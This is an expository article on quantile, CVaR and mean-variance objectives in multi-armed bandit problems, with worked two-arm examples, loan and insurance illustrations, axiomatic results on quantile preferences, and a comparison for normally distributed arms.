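# Quantile objectives in bandit problems as a form of risk control

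## What does it mean to rank options by a quantile?

In a bandit problem, a learner has to find out by trial which of several options is best. Each option gives a random reward whenever the learner tries it, and at the start the learner does not know the distribution of those rewards. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler in front of a row of them, each with its own hidden odds, has to decide which to play and how often. Researchers therefore call the options arms and each trial a pull. The problem entered the literature in 1933, when Thompson studied it for medical trials, where the arms are treatments and a pull is the treatment of one patient.

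Most of the theory takes the best arm to be the one with the highest mean reward. That is natural when only the average matters, but often variation matters too. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) describes a treatment that works best on average but varies so much between patients that some suffer adverse effects, so a doctor may reasonably choose one that is a little less effective but more consistent. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth L.A. and Jagannathan, 2022) gives the example of travelling to an important meeting, where a route with a slightly longer average time but little variation may be the better choice.

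A quantile objective is one way to build such a preference into the problem. The learner fixes a probability, say 90%, and compares arms by the highest reward level that each reaches with that probability, looking for the arm where this level is highest. An investor might compare portfolios by the loss that each will exceed only with some small chosen probability. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and one from computing, in which the operator of a group of servers may care about the 95th percentile of their delays because waiting for the slowest 5% of requests can account for half of the delay at the 99th percentile.

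### Arms and their distributions

Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and successive pulls give independent draws from it. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), gives the probability that the reward is at most x, and it describes the distribution completely. After n pulls of an arm, the learner can estimate F(x) by the fraction of the n rewards that were at most x.

A functional is any rule that turns a distribution into one number. The mean and the median are both functionals, and the choice of functional determines which arm counts as best. Tan and colleagues explain that the usual way to estimate a functional is to apply it to the estimated CDF as if that were the true one.

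An example with two arms shows how much depends on the choice. Arm A gives a reward of 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Arm B gives a reward of −10, 2 or 6, with probabilities 0.04, 0.16 and 0.8. Here and in every later formula, values are rewards rather than losses, so higher is better and the bad outcomes are at the low end of the distribution.

The mean of A is 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4. The mean of B is 0.04 × (−10) + 0.16 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.72. A learner that maximizes the mean should therefore choose B, even though B loses 10 once in 25 pulls on average.

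### The quantile

The τ-quantile of an arm is the lowest reward level at which the CDF has climbed to τ:

Q(τ) = the smallest x with F(x) ≥ τ, for a level τ between 0 and 1.

The CDF is below τ at every point below Q(τ), so the arm's reward is less than Q(τ) with probability at most τ. For τ = 0.1, this means the reward is at least Q(0.1) with probability at least 0.9.

The 0.1-quantile of an arm is the smallest reward at which its CDF is at least 0.1. Arm B's CDF is 0.04 at −10 and 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2 at the next reward, 2, so its 0.1-quantile is 2. Arm A's CDF is already 0.2 at its lowest reward, 3, so its 0.1-quantile is 3. Arm A is better by this measure.

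The median, or 0.5-quantile, reverses the order, since it is 4 for A and 6 for B. A ranks first at every level up to 0.2, and B ranks first at every level above it. Ranking arms by a quantile therefore requires choosing a level, and that choice reflects the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Lau and Scarlett (2025), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback*, note that a low level suits a decision-maker who wants to limit the damage in bad cases, while a high level suits one seeking the best outcomes an arm can produce.

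At a level of exactly 0.2, the ranking depends on which definition of the quantile is used. B's CDF stays at 0.2 from a reward of 2 until just before 6, so any number in that range could be called the 0.2-quantile. The definition above takes the lowest, so A wins by 3 to 2. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) also defines an upper quantile, the point where the CDF first rises above τ. The upper 0.2-quantile is 4 for A and 6 for B, so B wins. The two definitions differ only when the CDF is flat at exactly τ, but a learner that has only samples faces almost the same difficulty when the CDF is flat very near τ.

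The definition uses only the order of the rewards. Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues built their version of the problem on this property in *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015). Their example is a trial of pain medication in which patients describe their pain as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Averaging these answers makes no sense because the distances between them are undefined, but they have a median and a 0.1-quantile because they can be put in order.

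In finance, a quantile is called value-at-risk (VaR) and is usually applied to losses. If the loss is the reward with its sign reversed, the VaR at tail probability τ is −Q(τ), apart from the choice between lower and upper quantile. A bank's 95% VaR therefore corresponds to the 0.05-quantile of its rewards, with the sign reversed. The bandit and finance literatures can differ both in sign and in the end of the distribution from which they count the level.

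### CVaR and mean-variance

A low quantile marks where the bad tail begins but takes no account of how bad the outcomes beyond that point are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which many authors call expected shortfall, averages over the tail instead:

CVaR(τ) = (1/τ) × the integral of Q(u) for u from 0 to τ.

CVaR at level τ, also called expected shortfall, is the average reward in the worst fraction τ of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that VaR is the smallest loss among a portfolio's worst cases, while expected shortfall is the expected loss in those cases. They find it strange that risk managers ask about the smallest loss so much more often. For rewards, the 0.1-quantile is the best result within the worst tenth of cases, and CVaR at 0.1 is the average result within that tenth.

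Arm A's worst tenth consists entirely of 3s, so its CVaR at 0.1 is 3. Arm B's worst tenth contains all of the 0.04 probability of −10, and the remaining 0.06 comes from the outcome 2, so its CVaR is (0.04 × (−10) + 0.06 × 2) / 0.1 = −2.8.

Averaging all rewards at or below the 0.1-quantile does not always give the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. For B, those rewards are −10 and 2, which together have probability 0.2, twice the intended tail, so their average of −0.4 is too high. Acerbi and Tasche trace the error to individual outcomes that have positive probability. For a continuous distribution, this calculation agrees with the correct formula. Otherwise, the average must include only as much of such an outcome's probability as fits into the tail.

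*Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent formula that handles such lumps automatically. For any threshold x, the formula divides the average amount by which the reward falls short of x (counting zero when it does not) by τ, and subtracts the result from x. The CVaR is the largest value this gives for any x. For arm B the best threshold is 2, where the shortfall is 12 with probability 0.04, and 2 − 0.48/0.1 is again −2.8. The paper's application is advice to farmers on when to plant maize, with a level τ that the farmer can adjust. At τ = 1 the CVaR is the mean yield, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible yield.

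Mean-variance takes another route and charges an arm for spread of every kind. The variance is the average squared distance of the reward from its mean, and the functional is

mean − λ × variance,

where λ ≥ 0 sets the aversion to spread. With λ = 0 only the mean counts, and as λ grows the ranking comes closer to one by lowest variance alone. Authors write this in several ways. Sani and colleagues minimise the variance minus ρ times the mean, which gives the same ranking with λ = 1/ρ.

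Arm A has a variance of 0.4, and arm B has a variance of about 11.16. With λ = 0.1, the mean minus λ times the variance is 4 − 0.04 = 3.96 for A and about 4.72 − 1.12 = 3.60 for B.

| Functional | Arm A | Arm B | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4.72 | B |
| Median (0.5-quantile) | 4 | 6 | B |
| 0.1-quantile | 3 | 2 | A |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 3 | −2.8 | A |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.1 | 3.96 | about 3.60 | A |

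The last three rows agree for different reasons. The rare −10 contributes about 8.7 of B's variance of 11.16. Replacing it with 2 would raise B's CVaR from −2.8 to 2, but B's 0.1-quantile would stay at 2.

### What the learner is trying to achieve

So far the distributions have been known. A learner who has to discover them may have either of two aims, which call for different behaviour.

One goal is to do well along the way. Regret measures the total shortfall, over all rounds, against always playing the best arm. For a general functional, Tan and colleagues define it as the expected sum, over all pulls, of the difference between the best arm's value and the value of the arm pulled. Suppose a learner pulls the two arms above 100 times, 30 times for A and 70 for B. Under the mean, each pull of A adds 0.72 to the regret, for a total of 21.6. Under the 0.1-quantile, each pull of B adds 1, so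 the same sequence has a regret of 70.

The other aim, called best-arm identification, is to name the best arm at the end, regardless of the rewards received during the search. It fits a trial phase that comes before a lasting choice, and statisticians have studied it since the 1950s as ranking and identification. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) divide a strategy for it into rules for which arm to sample next, when to stop, and which arm to recommend. They also cite a result of Bubeck and colleagues that strategies designed for low regret do poorly at this task. A learner who wants good rewards now will seldom go back to an arm that looks inferior, even when a few more pulls of it would settle which arm is best.

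Best-arm identification comes in two forms. With fixed confidence, the learner chooses an error probability δ, for example 0.05, and samples until it can name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. Researchers call such a method δ-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and judge it by the average number of pulls it needs. With a fixed budget, the learner has a number of pulls fixed in advance and tries to minimize the probability of naming the wrong arm.

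The freedom to stop early saves many samples in a textbook case that Kaufmann and colleagues recall. Two arms have normally distributed rewards with a known common variance σ² and two known means that differ by Δ, and the only doubt is which arm has which mean. A test that may stop at any time needs about 2σ²/Δ² × log(1/δ) samples on average, and a test with a preset sample size needs about four times as many. But they prove that this advantage disappears once the means are unknown, as they are in a bandit problem. The two settings are then equally hard for two normal arms with known variances, and the fixed budget can even be easier for two arms whose rewards are only 0 or 1. In both settings, the number of pulls grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so cutting the error probability δ from 5% to 0.05% takes roughly two and a half times as many pulls.

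The scale of these numbers depends on how hard it is to distinguish samples from one distribution from samples from another. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihood under the first distribution to their likelihood under the second. When the divergence is small, the learner needs many pulls to tell the two distributions apart.

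### From the mean to risk-sensitive objectives

Bandit research took up objectives of this kind over about ten years. Sani and colleagues recount that earlier work on risk studied how much an algorithm's regret varies between runs, but still defined the best arm by its mean. Their own paper, first presented in 2012, ranked arms by mean-variance, the most familiar risk model, and acknowledged that there was no agreed definition of risk. According to Szörényi and colleagues, Yu and Nikolova defined the best arm by VaR and other risk measures in 2013. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, used CVaR, motivated by energy management, where a bad trial can force a supplier to buy extra power at a huge loss. *Functional Bandits* (2014) treated mean-variance, VaR and average value-at-risk, another name for CVaR, as instances of one general problem. Szörényi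 and colleagues followed in 2015 with quantile bandits, starting from rewards that are ordered but not numerical. A 2022 survey by Tan and colleagues found much less work on best-arm identification than on regret, with only VaR and CVaR explored, and left open which risk measure suits which application and how to set its level. Later papers have filled some of these gaps. Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, solve the fixed-confidence problem for entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), the worst mean over all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the arm's own. Chang (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, proves that one algorithm attains the lowest possible long-run regret for a wide class of functionals, including CVaR and mean-variance, when the rewards have a bounded density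 and light tails. The proof requires that a slight change in an arm's CDF change the functional only slightly. A quantile can fail that condition, since moving a tiny amount of probability in arm B from the reward 2 to the reward 6 raises its 0.2-quantile from 2 to 6.

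## What does maximising a quantile protect against, and what does it miss?

When a learner chooses the arm with the highest τ-quantile, Q(τ), the reward from a single pull is at least Q(τ) with probability at least 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, the learner in the earlier example chooses arm A, whose reward is never below 3, over arm B, whose reward is at least 3 on only 80% of pulls.

Q(τ) is also the highest reward level an arm can guarantee with probability 1 − τ, except in one borderline case. For any higher level x, the reward falls short of x whenever it is at most Q(τ), which happens with probability at least τ. The arm therefore reaches x with probability at most 1 − τ. The probability can equal 1 − τ only if the CDF is flat at height τ, which is the borderline case where the lower and upper quantiles differ.

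A high mean gives no such guarantee. Arm B has a mean of 4.72, but so does an arm that yields a reward of 472 on one pull in a hundred and 0 on the others. The quantile guarantee holds for any reward distribution. However, it applies only to individual pulls, and if the learner estimates Q(τ) from samples, the guarantee is only as accurate as that estimate.

### How the level sets the attitude to risk

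Decision theorists have long studied two extreme rules for choosing under uncertainty. Maxmin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best, and maxmax picks the option whose best possible outcome is best. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, treats them as the two ends of a family of rules that maximise the τ-quantile, with maxmin at τ = 0 and maxmax at τ = 1. Critics of maxmin usually object that a person who followed it would never invest or drive, because the worst outcome of either is terrible, however unlikely. A level such as τ = 0.05 is still cautious, but it lets the decision-maker disregard terrible outcomes that are very unlikely.

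*Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) makes the link between τ and caution exact. It defines one distribution as riskier than another if its CDF is at least as high up to some crossing point and at most as high beyond it, so the riskier option has more probability on both low and high rewards. Arm B is riskier than arm A in this sense because only B has any probability below 3, both CDFs are 0.2 between 3 and 4, and A's CDF is higher from 4 until just before 6. Manski proves that a quantile maximiser never does better with the riskier arm if τ is at most that arm's CDF at the crossing point, and never does better with the safer arm if τ is above it. In the example, the preferred arm changes at τ = 0.2, as the direct calculation found.

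So if a learner with a given τ prefers the riskier of two such arms, a learner with a higher τ will not prefer the safer one. Unlike the usual economic definition of increased risk, this definition does not require the two arms to have the same mean. But if their CDFs cross several times, neither arm is riskier by this definition.

Manski also describes a quantile as a best prediction. Suppose a prediction of an arm's reward is penalised in proportion to its error. If the penalty per unit is nine times as large for predicting too high as for predicting too low, the 0.1-quantile minimises the expected penalty. If the two penalties are equal, the median does.

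The median is therefore a poor choice for a learner worried about bad outcomes. If B paid 6 with probability 0.51 and −10 with probability 0.49, its median would still be 6, above A's median of 4. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, identify a symmetry that sets the median apart from all other quantiles. When rewards are turned into losses by changing their sign, the median of the losses is minus the median of the rewards, provided the median is unique, whereas the 0.1-quantile of the losses is minus the 0.9-quantile of the rewards. The median treats the good and bad ends of the distribution alike, but that does not make it risk-neutral, and Manski sees no compelling theoretical reason to call any particular quantile risk-neutral.

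### Outcomes that can only be put in order

Quantiles follow any change of scale that keeps the outcomes in order. If m is a continuous, strictly increasing function and X is an arm's reward, then

the τ-quantile of m(X) = m(the τ-quantile of X).

The mean has this property only when m is a straight line. Suppose a learner weighs losses ten times as heavily as gains, and so multiplies every negative reward by ten. B's mean drops from 4.72 to 1.12, below A's mean of 4, which reverses the ranking by means. The 0.1-quantiles are still 3 for A and 2 for B, and the medians are still 4 and 6. A learner who ranks by a quantile does not have to decide how much worse a loss of 10 is than a loss of 1.

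When outcomes are not numbers, an average depends on how they are scored, and there may be no basis for choosing the scores. In the pain trial of Szörényi and colleagues, patients give one of four answers, from no pain to severe pain. One drug might leave every patient with mild pain, while another removes the pain of 60% of patients and leaves the other 40% in severe pain. If the four answers score 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first drug has the higher average, 3 against 2.8. If "no pain" scores 10 instead of 4, the second drug has the higher average, 6.4 against 3. The patients' answers give no reason to prefer either scoring. Under both, the 0.1-quantile is "mild" for the first drug and "severe" for the second.

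Rostek makes the same point about school grades, careers and online ratings. Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, ranks options by their average numerical utility. The numbers assigned to these outcomes are arbitrary, and the recommended choice may depend on them rather than on how the outcomes are ranked.

### What the axioms assume

Manski started from the quantile and derived its properties. One is that an arm never has a higher quantile than an arm that first-order dominates it, though the two may tie. One arm dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold, and more likely to exceed some.

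Chambers (2009) showed in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* that quantiles are the only functionals that follow every continuous, strictly increasing change of scale, respect first-order dominance, and satisfy a technical continuity condition. Fadina and colleagues later reached the same conclusion from one axiom, which requires the functional to follow changes of scale even if they are flat in places and so make some different outcomes equal. They proved that this axiom implies respect for dominance. Any single-number summary of an arm that satisfies the axiom must therefore be a quantile.

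Both results take the probabilities as given. Rostek instead starts from a person's choices and derives the probabilities and τ together. The person chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the choices satisfy five axioms:

- The person can rank all acts consistently.
- The person is not indifferent among all of them.
- The states can be divided into events so small that adding one of them does not reverse a strict preference between simple bets.
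- If the person's choices treat one event as likelier than another, changing the outcomes elsewhere does not reverse that judgement.
- Every act has a "pivotal" event. A better outcome on that event makes the act better, and outcomes elsewhere do not matter as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it.

Rostek proves, under a mild condition on the set of outcomes, that these axioms hold exactly when the person maximises a quantile at one fixed level. If that level is strictly between 0 and 1, the person's choices also determine a unique set of probabilities.

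The last axiom is the controversial one. For arm B at τ = 0.1, the pivotal event is a reward of 2. Under the axiom, the −10 could be replaced by any reward up to 2, and the 6 by any reward of at least 2, without changing the arm's value. Expected utility weights every outcome by its probability, and risk aversion comes from a utility function that flattens as rewards rise, whereas a quantile maximiser's attitude to risk depends only on τ.

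The two theories also differ on mixtures. Expected utility satisfies independence, which means that a person who prefers X to Y must still prefer X when both are mixed, at the same odds, with the same third prospect. Quantile preferences can violate this rule. Suppose X pays 3 for certain, and Y pays 0 with probability 0.15 and 10 otherwise. At τ = 0.1, the quantile is 3 for X and 0 for Y, so X is preferred. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first, where heads pays 20 in either case and tails leads to X or Y as before. The 0.1-quantile of the mixture with X is still 3. In the mixture with Y, the chance of 0 has halved to 0.075, so the 0.1-quantile is 10 and the preference reverses.

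Anyone who thinks rationality requires independence would have to reject quantile preferences as irrational because of this example. Manski is more permissive and holds that any consistent ranking of probability distributions that respects dominance can count as rational. He presents the quantile model as one possible model alongside expected utility, without claiming that it is better.

### Losses below the quantile

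Suppose that the worst reward of arm B is −1000 instead of −10, with the same probability of 0.04. The mean of B falls from 4.72 to

0.04 × (−1000) + 0.16 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = −34.88.

B's 0.1-quantile is still 2, because the CDF still passes 0.1 at a reward of 2. The guarantee also still holds, because B gives a reward of at least 2 with probability 0.96. The guarantee limits how often the reward falls below 2, but not how far below it falls.

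This does no harm in the choice between A and B, because A has the higher 0.1-quantile anyway, but it does when the alternative to B is an arm that always pays 1.9. A learner who maximises the 0.1-quantile will choose the altered arm B, accepting a 4% chance of losing 1000 in order to raise the 0.1-quantile by 0.1. Making the loss larger would not change this choice, but raising its probability to 0.1 would.

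Lowering τ to 0.04 or less would make the quantile reflect this loss, but at τ = 0.02 a large loss with a probability of 0.01 could still have no effect on it. The quantile also doesn't reflect the size of the highest rewards, so raising B's best reward from 6 to 6 million would leave its 0.1-quantile at 2.

Under expected utility theory, every risk-averse person buys full insurance cover at a fair price. Rostek shows that a quantile maximiser with any τ above 0 does not, because cover against losses beyond the quantile raises the premium without raising the quantile. Those with a lower τ buy more cover, but all of them leave the most extreme losses uninsured, even though many people buy insurance for exactly those losses.

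Maximising a quantile also conflicts with strict dominance. The original arm B dominates the altered one, but a quantile maximiser is indifferent between them because they have the same 0.1-quantile. Manski considers this a weakness of the model and proposes breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third, and so on. If the second level is 0.02, the learner prefers the original arm, whose 0.02-quantile is −10 rather than −1000. This method only breaks exact ties, so it doesn't help a learner choosing between the altered arm B and the sure 1.9, whose 0.1-quantiles differ.

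Another remedy is to let the permitted probability depend on the reward, which gives a Λ-quantile. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) gives axioms for this generalisation. A learner could, for example, set the permitted probability at 0.1 for rewards of zero or more and at 0.01 for negative rewards, then value an arm at the smallest reward where its CDF reaches the permitted probability for that reward. The altered arm B then has a value of −1000, and the learner prefers the sure 1.9. A loss with a probability below 0.01 still has no effect on an arm's value.

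### Adding risks together

A second fault appears when risks are combined. Tan and colleagues recount that in 1999 Artzner and co-authors proposed four properties a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For a functional of rewards, the first property is that a prospect whose reward is never less than another's has at least as high a value. The second is that adding a fixed amount to every reward raises the value by that amount. The third is that multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number. The fourth is that the value of two prospects held together is at least the sum of their separate values. When stated in terms of losses, this last property is called subadditivity.

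Quantiles have the first three properties, and the second and third are simply changes of scale. They lack the fourth. Consider two independent loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing, leaving interest aside. The 0.05-quantile of each loan is 0, because a loss has a probability below 0.05. For the two loans together, the probability of at least one loss is

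1 − 0.96² = 0.0784.

The probability of losing at least 100 on the two loans together is above 0.05, so the pair has a 0.05-quantile of −100, even though each loan alone has a 0.05-quantile of 0. If two departments of a bank each held one of these loans, both could report a 0.05-quantile of 0 while the bank's was −100.

This can also lead to a bad choice between arms. Suppose one arm is the pair of loans, and the other is a single loan of twice the size, which loses 200 with probability 0.04. Both have a mean of −8. The double loan has a 0.05-quantile of 0 and the pair has one of −100, so a quantile maximiser chooses the double loan. But the double loan is 25 times as likely to lose 200, since the pair loses that much only if both loans fail, which has probability 0.0016.

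| Investment | Mean | 0.05-quantile | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | −4 | 0 | −80 |
| Two independent loans | −8 | −100 | −103.2 |
| One loan of double size | −8 | 0 | −160 |

The result depends on the level. At τ = 0.03, the quantile is −100 for a single loan, −100 for the pair and −200 for the double loan, so spreading the money looks better, as it should. The problem at 0.05 arises because the chance that a single loan defaults is just below the level, while the chance that at least one of two loans defaults is above it.

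### How CVaR repairs both faults

CVaR averages over the tail, so it depends on the size of the losses there. When arm B's worst reward changes from −10 to −1000, its CVaR at 0.1 falls from −2.8 to −398.8. A learner maximising CVaR chooses the guaranteed reward of 1.9 in both cases.

CVaR also has the fourth property of coherence. Over the worst 5% of cases for the pair of loans, each loan's average result cannot be lower than its average over its own worst 5%, which is −80. The CVaR of the pair therefore cannot be lower than −160. It is −103.2, because the two loans rarely fail together. The double loan has a CVaR of −160, so a learner who maximises CVaR chooses the pair.

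A learner that maximises CVaR still has a probability guarantee. An arm's CVaR is the average of its worst outcomes, and its τ-quantile is the best of those outcomes, so the CVaR is never above the quantile. The reward is therefore at least the CVaR with probability at least 1 − τ, though this guarantee is often much weaker than the one for the quantile.

Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prefer CVaR to VaR because CVaR is coherent. Recent international banking rules have also moved towards CVaR. However, CVaR requires the distances between outcomes to be meaningful, and it is harder to estimate because its value depends on rare events that a learner may hardly ever see.

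### When it is right to ignore the tail

In some problems, the size of a shortfall has no meaning or doesn't matter. It has no meaning in the pain trial, where patients' answers have a 0.1-quantile but no CVaR.

Rostek also answers the objection from coherence. Rostek reads Artzner and co-authors as objecting that VaR misses the risks that matter to someone who maximises a mean and wants to diversify. A quantile maximiser cares instead about the chance of falling below a given outcome, and has no general wish to diversify. Rostek therefore advises against quantile maximisation wherever the spread of outcomes matters. This makes the theory consistent, but it does not help a lender with the two loans, for whom a loss of 200 is worse than a loss of 100.

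Rau-Bredow (2019) criticises subadditivity in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, arguing that merging two banks can create extra risk and force a deposit insurance scheme to pay out more. If so, a subadditive measure, which never rates a combination as riskier than the sum of its parts, may be wrong about some real combinations. This objection does not defend the quantile in the loan example, because those loans are independent and combining them changes neither.

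A quantile's insensitivity to extremes can be an advantage when the data come from people with an interest in the result. Rostek imagines a planner who asks citizens how dense a road network should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the planner adopts the mean answer, citizens have a reason to exaggerate. With ten citizens whose true preferences are spread evenly over the scale, everyone who wants less than 0.45 answers 0 and everyone who wants more than 0.55 answers 1. Citizens gain nothing by exaggerating if the planner adopts the median instead. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare for every population size, even though the planner aimed to maximise the citizens' total welfare.

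Maximising a quantile is also defensible when all losses past some threshold are equally bad. A firm that goes bankrupt after losing 5 may not care whether it has lost 10 or 1000, at least if its owners are not liable for the rest. The change to arm B makes no difference to such a firm, but CVaR would still give weight to it.

This defence supports a related rule more directly than it supports the quantile. Under that rule, which Manski calls the utility mass model, the learner chooses the option most likely to exceed a fixed threshold. The quantile rule instead fixes the probability and maximises the level. The two are closely connected, since an arm's τ-quantile is above a threshold exactly when the arm's chance of an outcome at or below the threshold is less than τ. Szörényi and colleagues note that if the learner knew the highest τ-quantile among the arms in advance, the task would reduce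 to an ordinary bandit problem with a reward of 1 for reaching that level and 0 for missing it.

But the two rules can choose differently. If the firm goes bankrupt at −5, arm B bankrupts it with probability 0.04, and the arm that always pays 1.9 never does. The utility mass rule chooses the sure 1.9. The 0.1-quantile rule chooses B, by 2 to 1.9, because it allows any chance of bankruptcy below 0.1 and compares the arms only by their 0.1-quantiles. A quantile objective suits the firm only if the firm is indifferent between a 4% chance of bankruptcy and none.

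## When do mean, variance and quantile objectives choose different arms?

The mean, the quantiles and CVaR agree when one arm first-order dominates the other. The dominating arm has a CDF that is never above the other arm's, so its τ-quantile is at least as high at every level τ. The mean averages the quantiles at all levels, and CVaR averages those up to τ, so both are also at least as high for the dominating arm.

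Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7, another pays 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise pay 0. The mean objective chooses the first arm, since the means are 0.7 and 0.5. The 0.1-quantile and the CVaR at level 0.1 are both 0 for each arm, so neither objective distinguishes between them.

Hamel (2018) points out in *Monetary Measures of Risk* that quantiles characterise first-order dominance. If one of two different arms has a quantile at least as high as the other's at every level, it dominates. Two quantile levels, or the mean and a quantile, can therefore rank a pair of arms in opposite orders only if the arms' CDFs cross.

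Mean, variance and quantile objectives often choose different arms when an arm usually helps but rarely causes harm. In *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018) describe a drug with a high success rate and a non-negligible fatality rate, which may have the best average result. They suggest using CVaR to control the risk of death. Deaths would affect the 0.1-quantile only if the fatality rate reached 10%.

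CVaR and the quantile can also rank arms differently at the same level. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that one arm's CVaR is at least as high as another's if its CDF is no higher than the other's at every reward up to the other arm's quantile. In the earlier example, arm A pays 3, 4 or 5 and arm B pays −10, 2 or 6, and B's CDF is at least as high as A's at every reward below 4. A therefore has the higher CVaR at every level up to 0.2, where it also has the higher quantile. Above 0.2, B has the higher quantile, but A has the higher CVaR until τ reaches 0.54, because B's average still includes the −10.

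An arm second-order dominates another if its CVaR is at least as high at every level, and every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility then finds it at least as good. Under this weaker kind of dominance, the dominated arm can still have the higher quantile. For example, the two independent loans of the previous section second-order dominate the single loan of double size, but the double loan has the higher 0.05-quantile.

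### Families of arms that leave nothing to choose

*Stochastic Top-K Subset Bandits with Linear Space and Non-Linear Feedback* (2018) assumes that one arm in every pair dominates the other, and notes that this is true of arms whose rewards are always 0 or 1 and of arms with exponentially distributed rewards.

Both are examples of a one-parameter canonical exponential family. In such a family, the probability or density of a reward x has the form

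e^(θx − ψ(θ)) × a fixed function of x,

where θ is the only thing that differs between arms and ψ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising θ shifts probability towards higher rewards. Poisson counts form such a family, and so do normal distributions with the same known variance.

Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, prove that the best arm by mean in such a family is also best by VaR and CVaR. The proof looks at how the chance of reaching a threshold a changes with θ:

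rate of change of P(X ≥ a) = P(X ≥ a) × (mean of the rewards that are at least a − mean of all rewards).

The average of the rewards that are at least a is never below the average of all rewards, so the right-hand side is never negative. An arm with a higher θ is therefore at least as likely as one with a lower θ to reach any given threshold, so it dominates. The quantiles may still tie, as they did for the arms with rewards of 0 or 1.

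Ahmadipour and Garivier extend the result to EVaR, the worst mean within a KL divergence of ρ from the arm's own distribution. For rewards, the EVaR of an arm in the family is the largest value, over all z > 0, of

(ψ(θ) − ψ(θ − z) − ρ) / z.

Because ψ is convex, its slope increases with θ. For each z, the difference ψ(θ) − ψ(θ − z) therefore grows with θ, and so does the largest value over z. The slope of ψ at θ is the arm's mean, so the mean also grows with θ, and the two rankings are the same.

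A learner who knows that the arms belong to one of these families can use an ordinary method for finding the highest mean, and the arm it finds will also be a best arm by any of these risk measures. An experiment on arms that pay 0 or 1 is also a weak test of whether an algorithm handles risk well. Some theoretical guarantees have a similar limitation. Cassel and colleagues observe that Galichet and colleagues analysed the average reward of their CVaR-based algorithm by assuming that the arm with the best mean also had the best CVaR.

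The result does not extend to mean-variance. A Poisson arm with mean m also has variance m, so its mean-variance score is m(1 − λ). If λ is above 1, arms with larger means score lower, even though they dominate arms with smaller means.

### Normally distributed rewards

Normal, or Gaussian, arms with different variances give the simplest real disagreement. A normal distribution has two parameters, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance. The two objectives are then

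τ-quantile = μ + z(τ)σ,

mean-variance = μ − λσ²,

where z(τ) is the τ-quantile of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about −1.28 at τ = 0.1, −0.67 at τ = 0.25 and 0 at τ = 0.5.

If one arm has the higher mean and the lower standard deviation, the mean, mean-variance, CVaR and every quantile up to the median all rank it first. These objectives can differ only when the arm with the higher mean also has the higher standard deviation. Let arm C have mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and arm D have mean 7 and standard deviation 3.

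| Objective | Arm C | Arm D | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 7 | D |
| 0.25-quantile | 4.33 | 4.98 | D |
| 0.1-quantile | 3.72 | 3.16 | C |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | D |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | C |

The quantiles are equal when 5 + z = 7 + 3z, so z = −1 and τ is about 0.16. C has the higher quantile below that level and D above it. The mean-variance scores are equal when 5 − λ = 7 − 9λ, or λ = 0.25. The quantile ranking of any two normal arms with different standard deviations changes at exactly one level, because their CDFs cross exactly once.

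An indifference curve joins the combinations of σ and μ that score equally under an objective. On a graph with σ on the horizontal axis and μ on the vertical axis, the curves for the 0.1-quantile are straight lines, μ = constant + 1.28σ, so an arm needs 1.28 units of extra mean to offset each extra unit of standard deviation, whatever its current σ. The curves for mean-variance are parabolas, μ = constant + λσ², with slope 2λσ, so the extra mean needed grows with σ. At λ = 0.2, it is less than the 0.1-quantile requires when σ is below 3.2 and more when σ is above 3.2.

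The parabolas can be derived from expected utility. Johnstone and Lindley (2013) show in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* that a person with utility 1 − e^(−κx), where κ measures aversion to risk, ranks normal distributions by μ − κσ²/2. This is the mean-variance objective with λ = κ/2.

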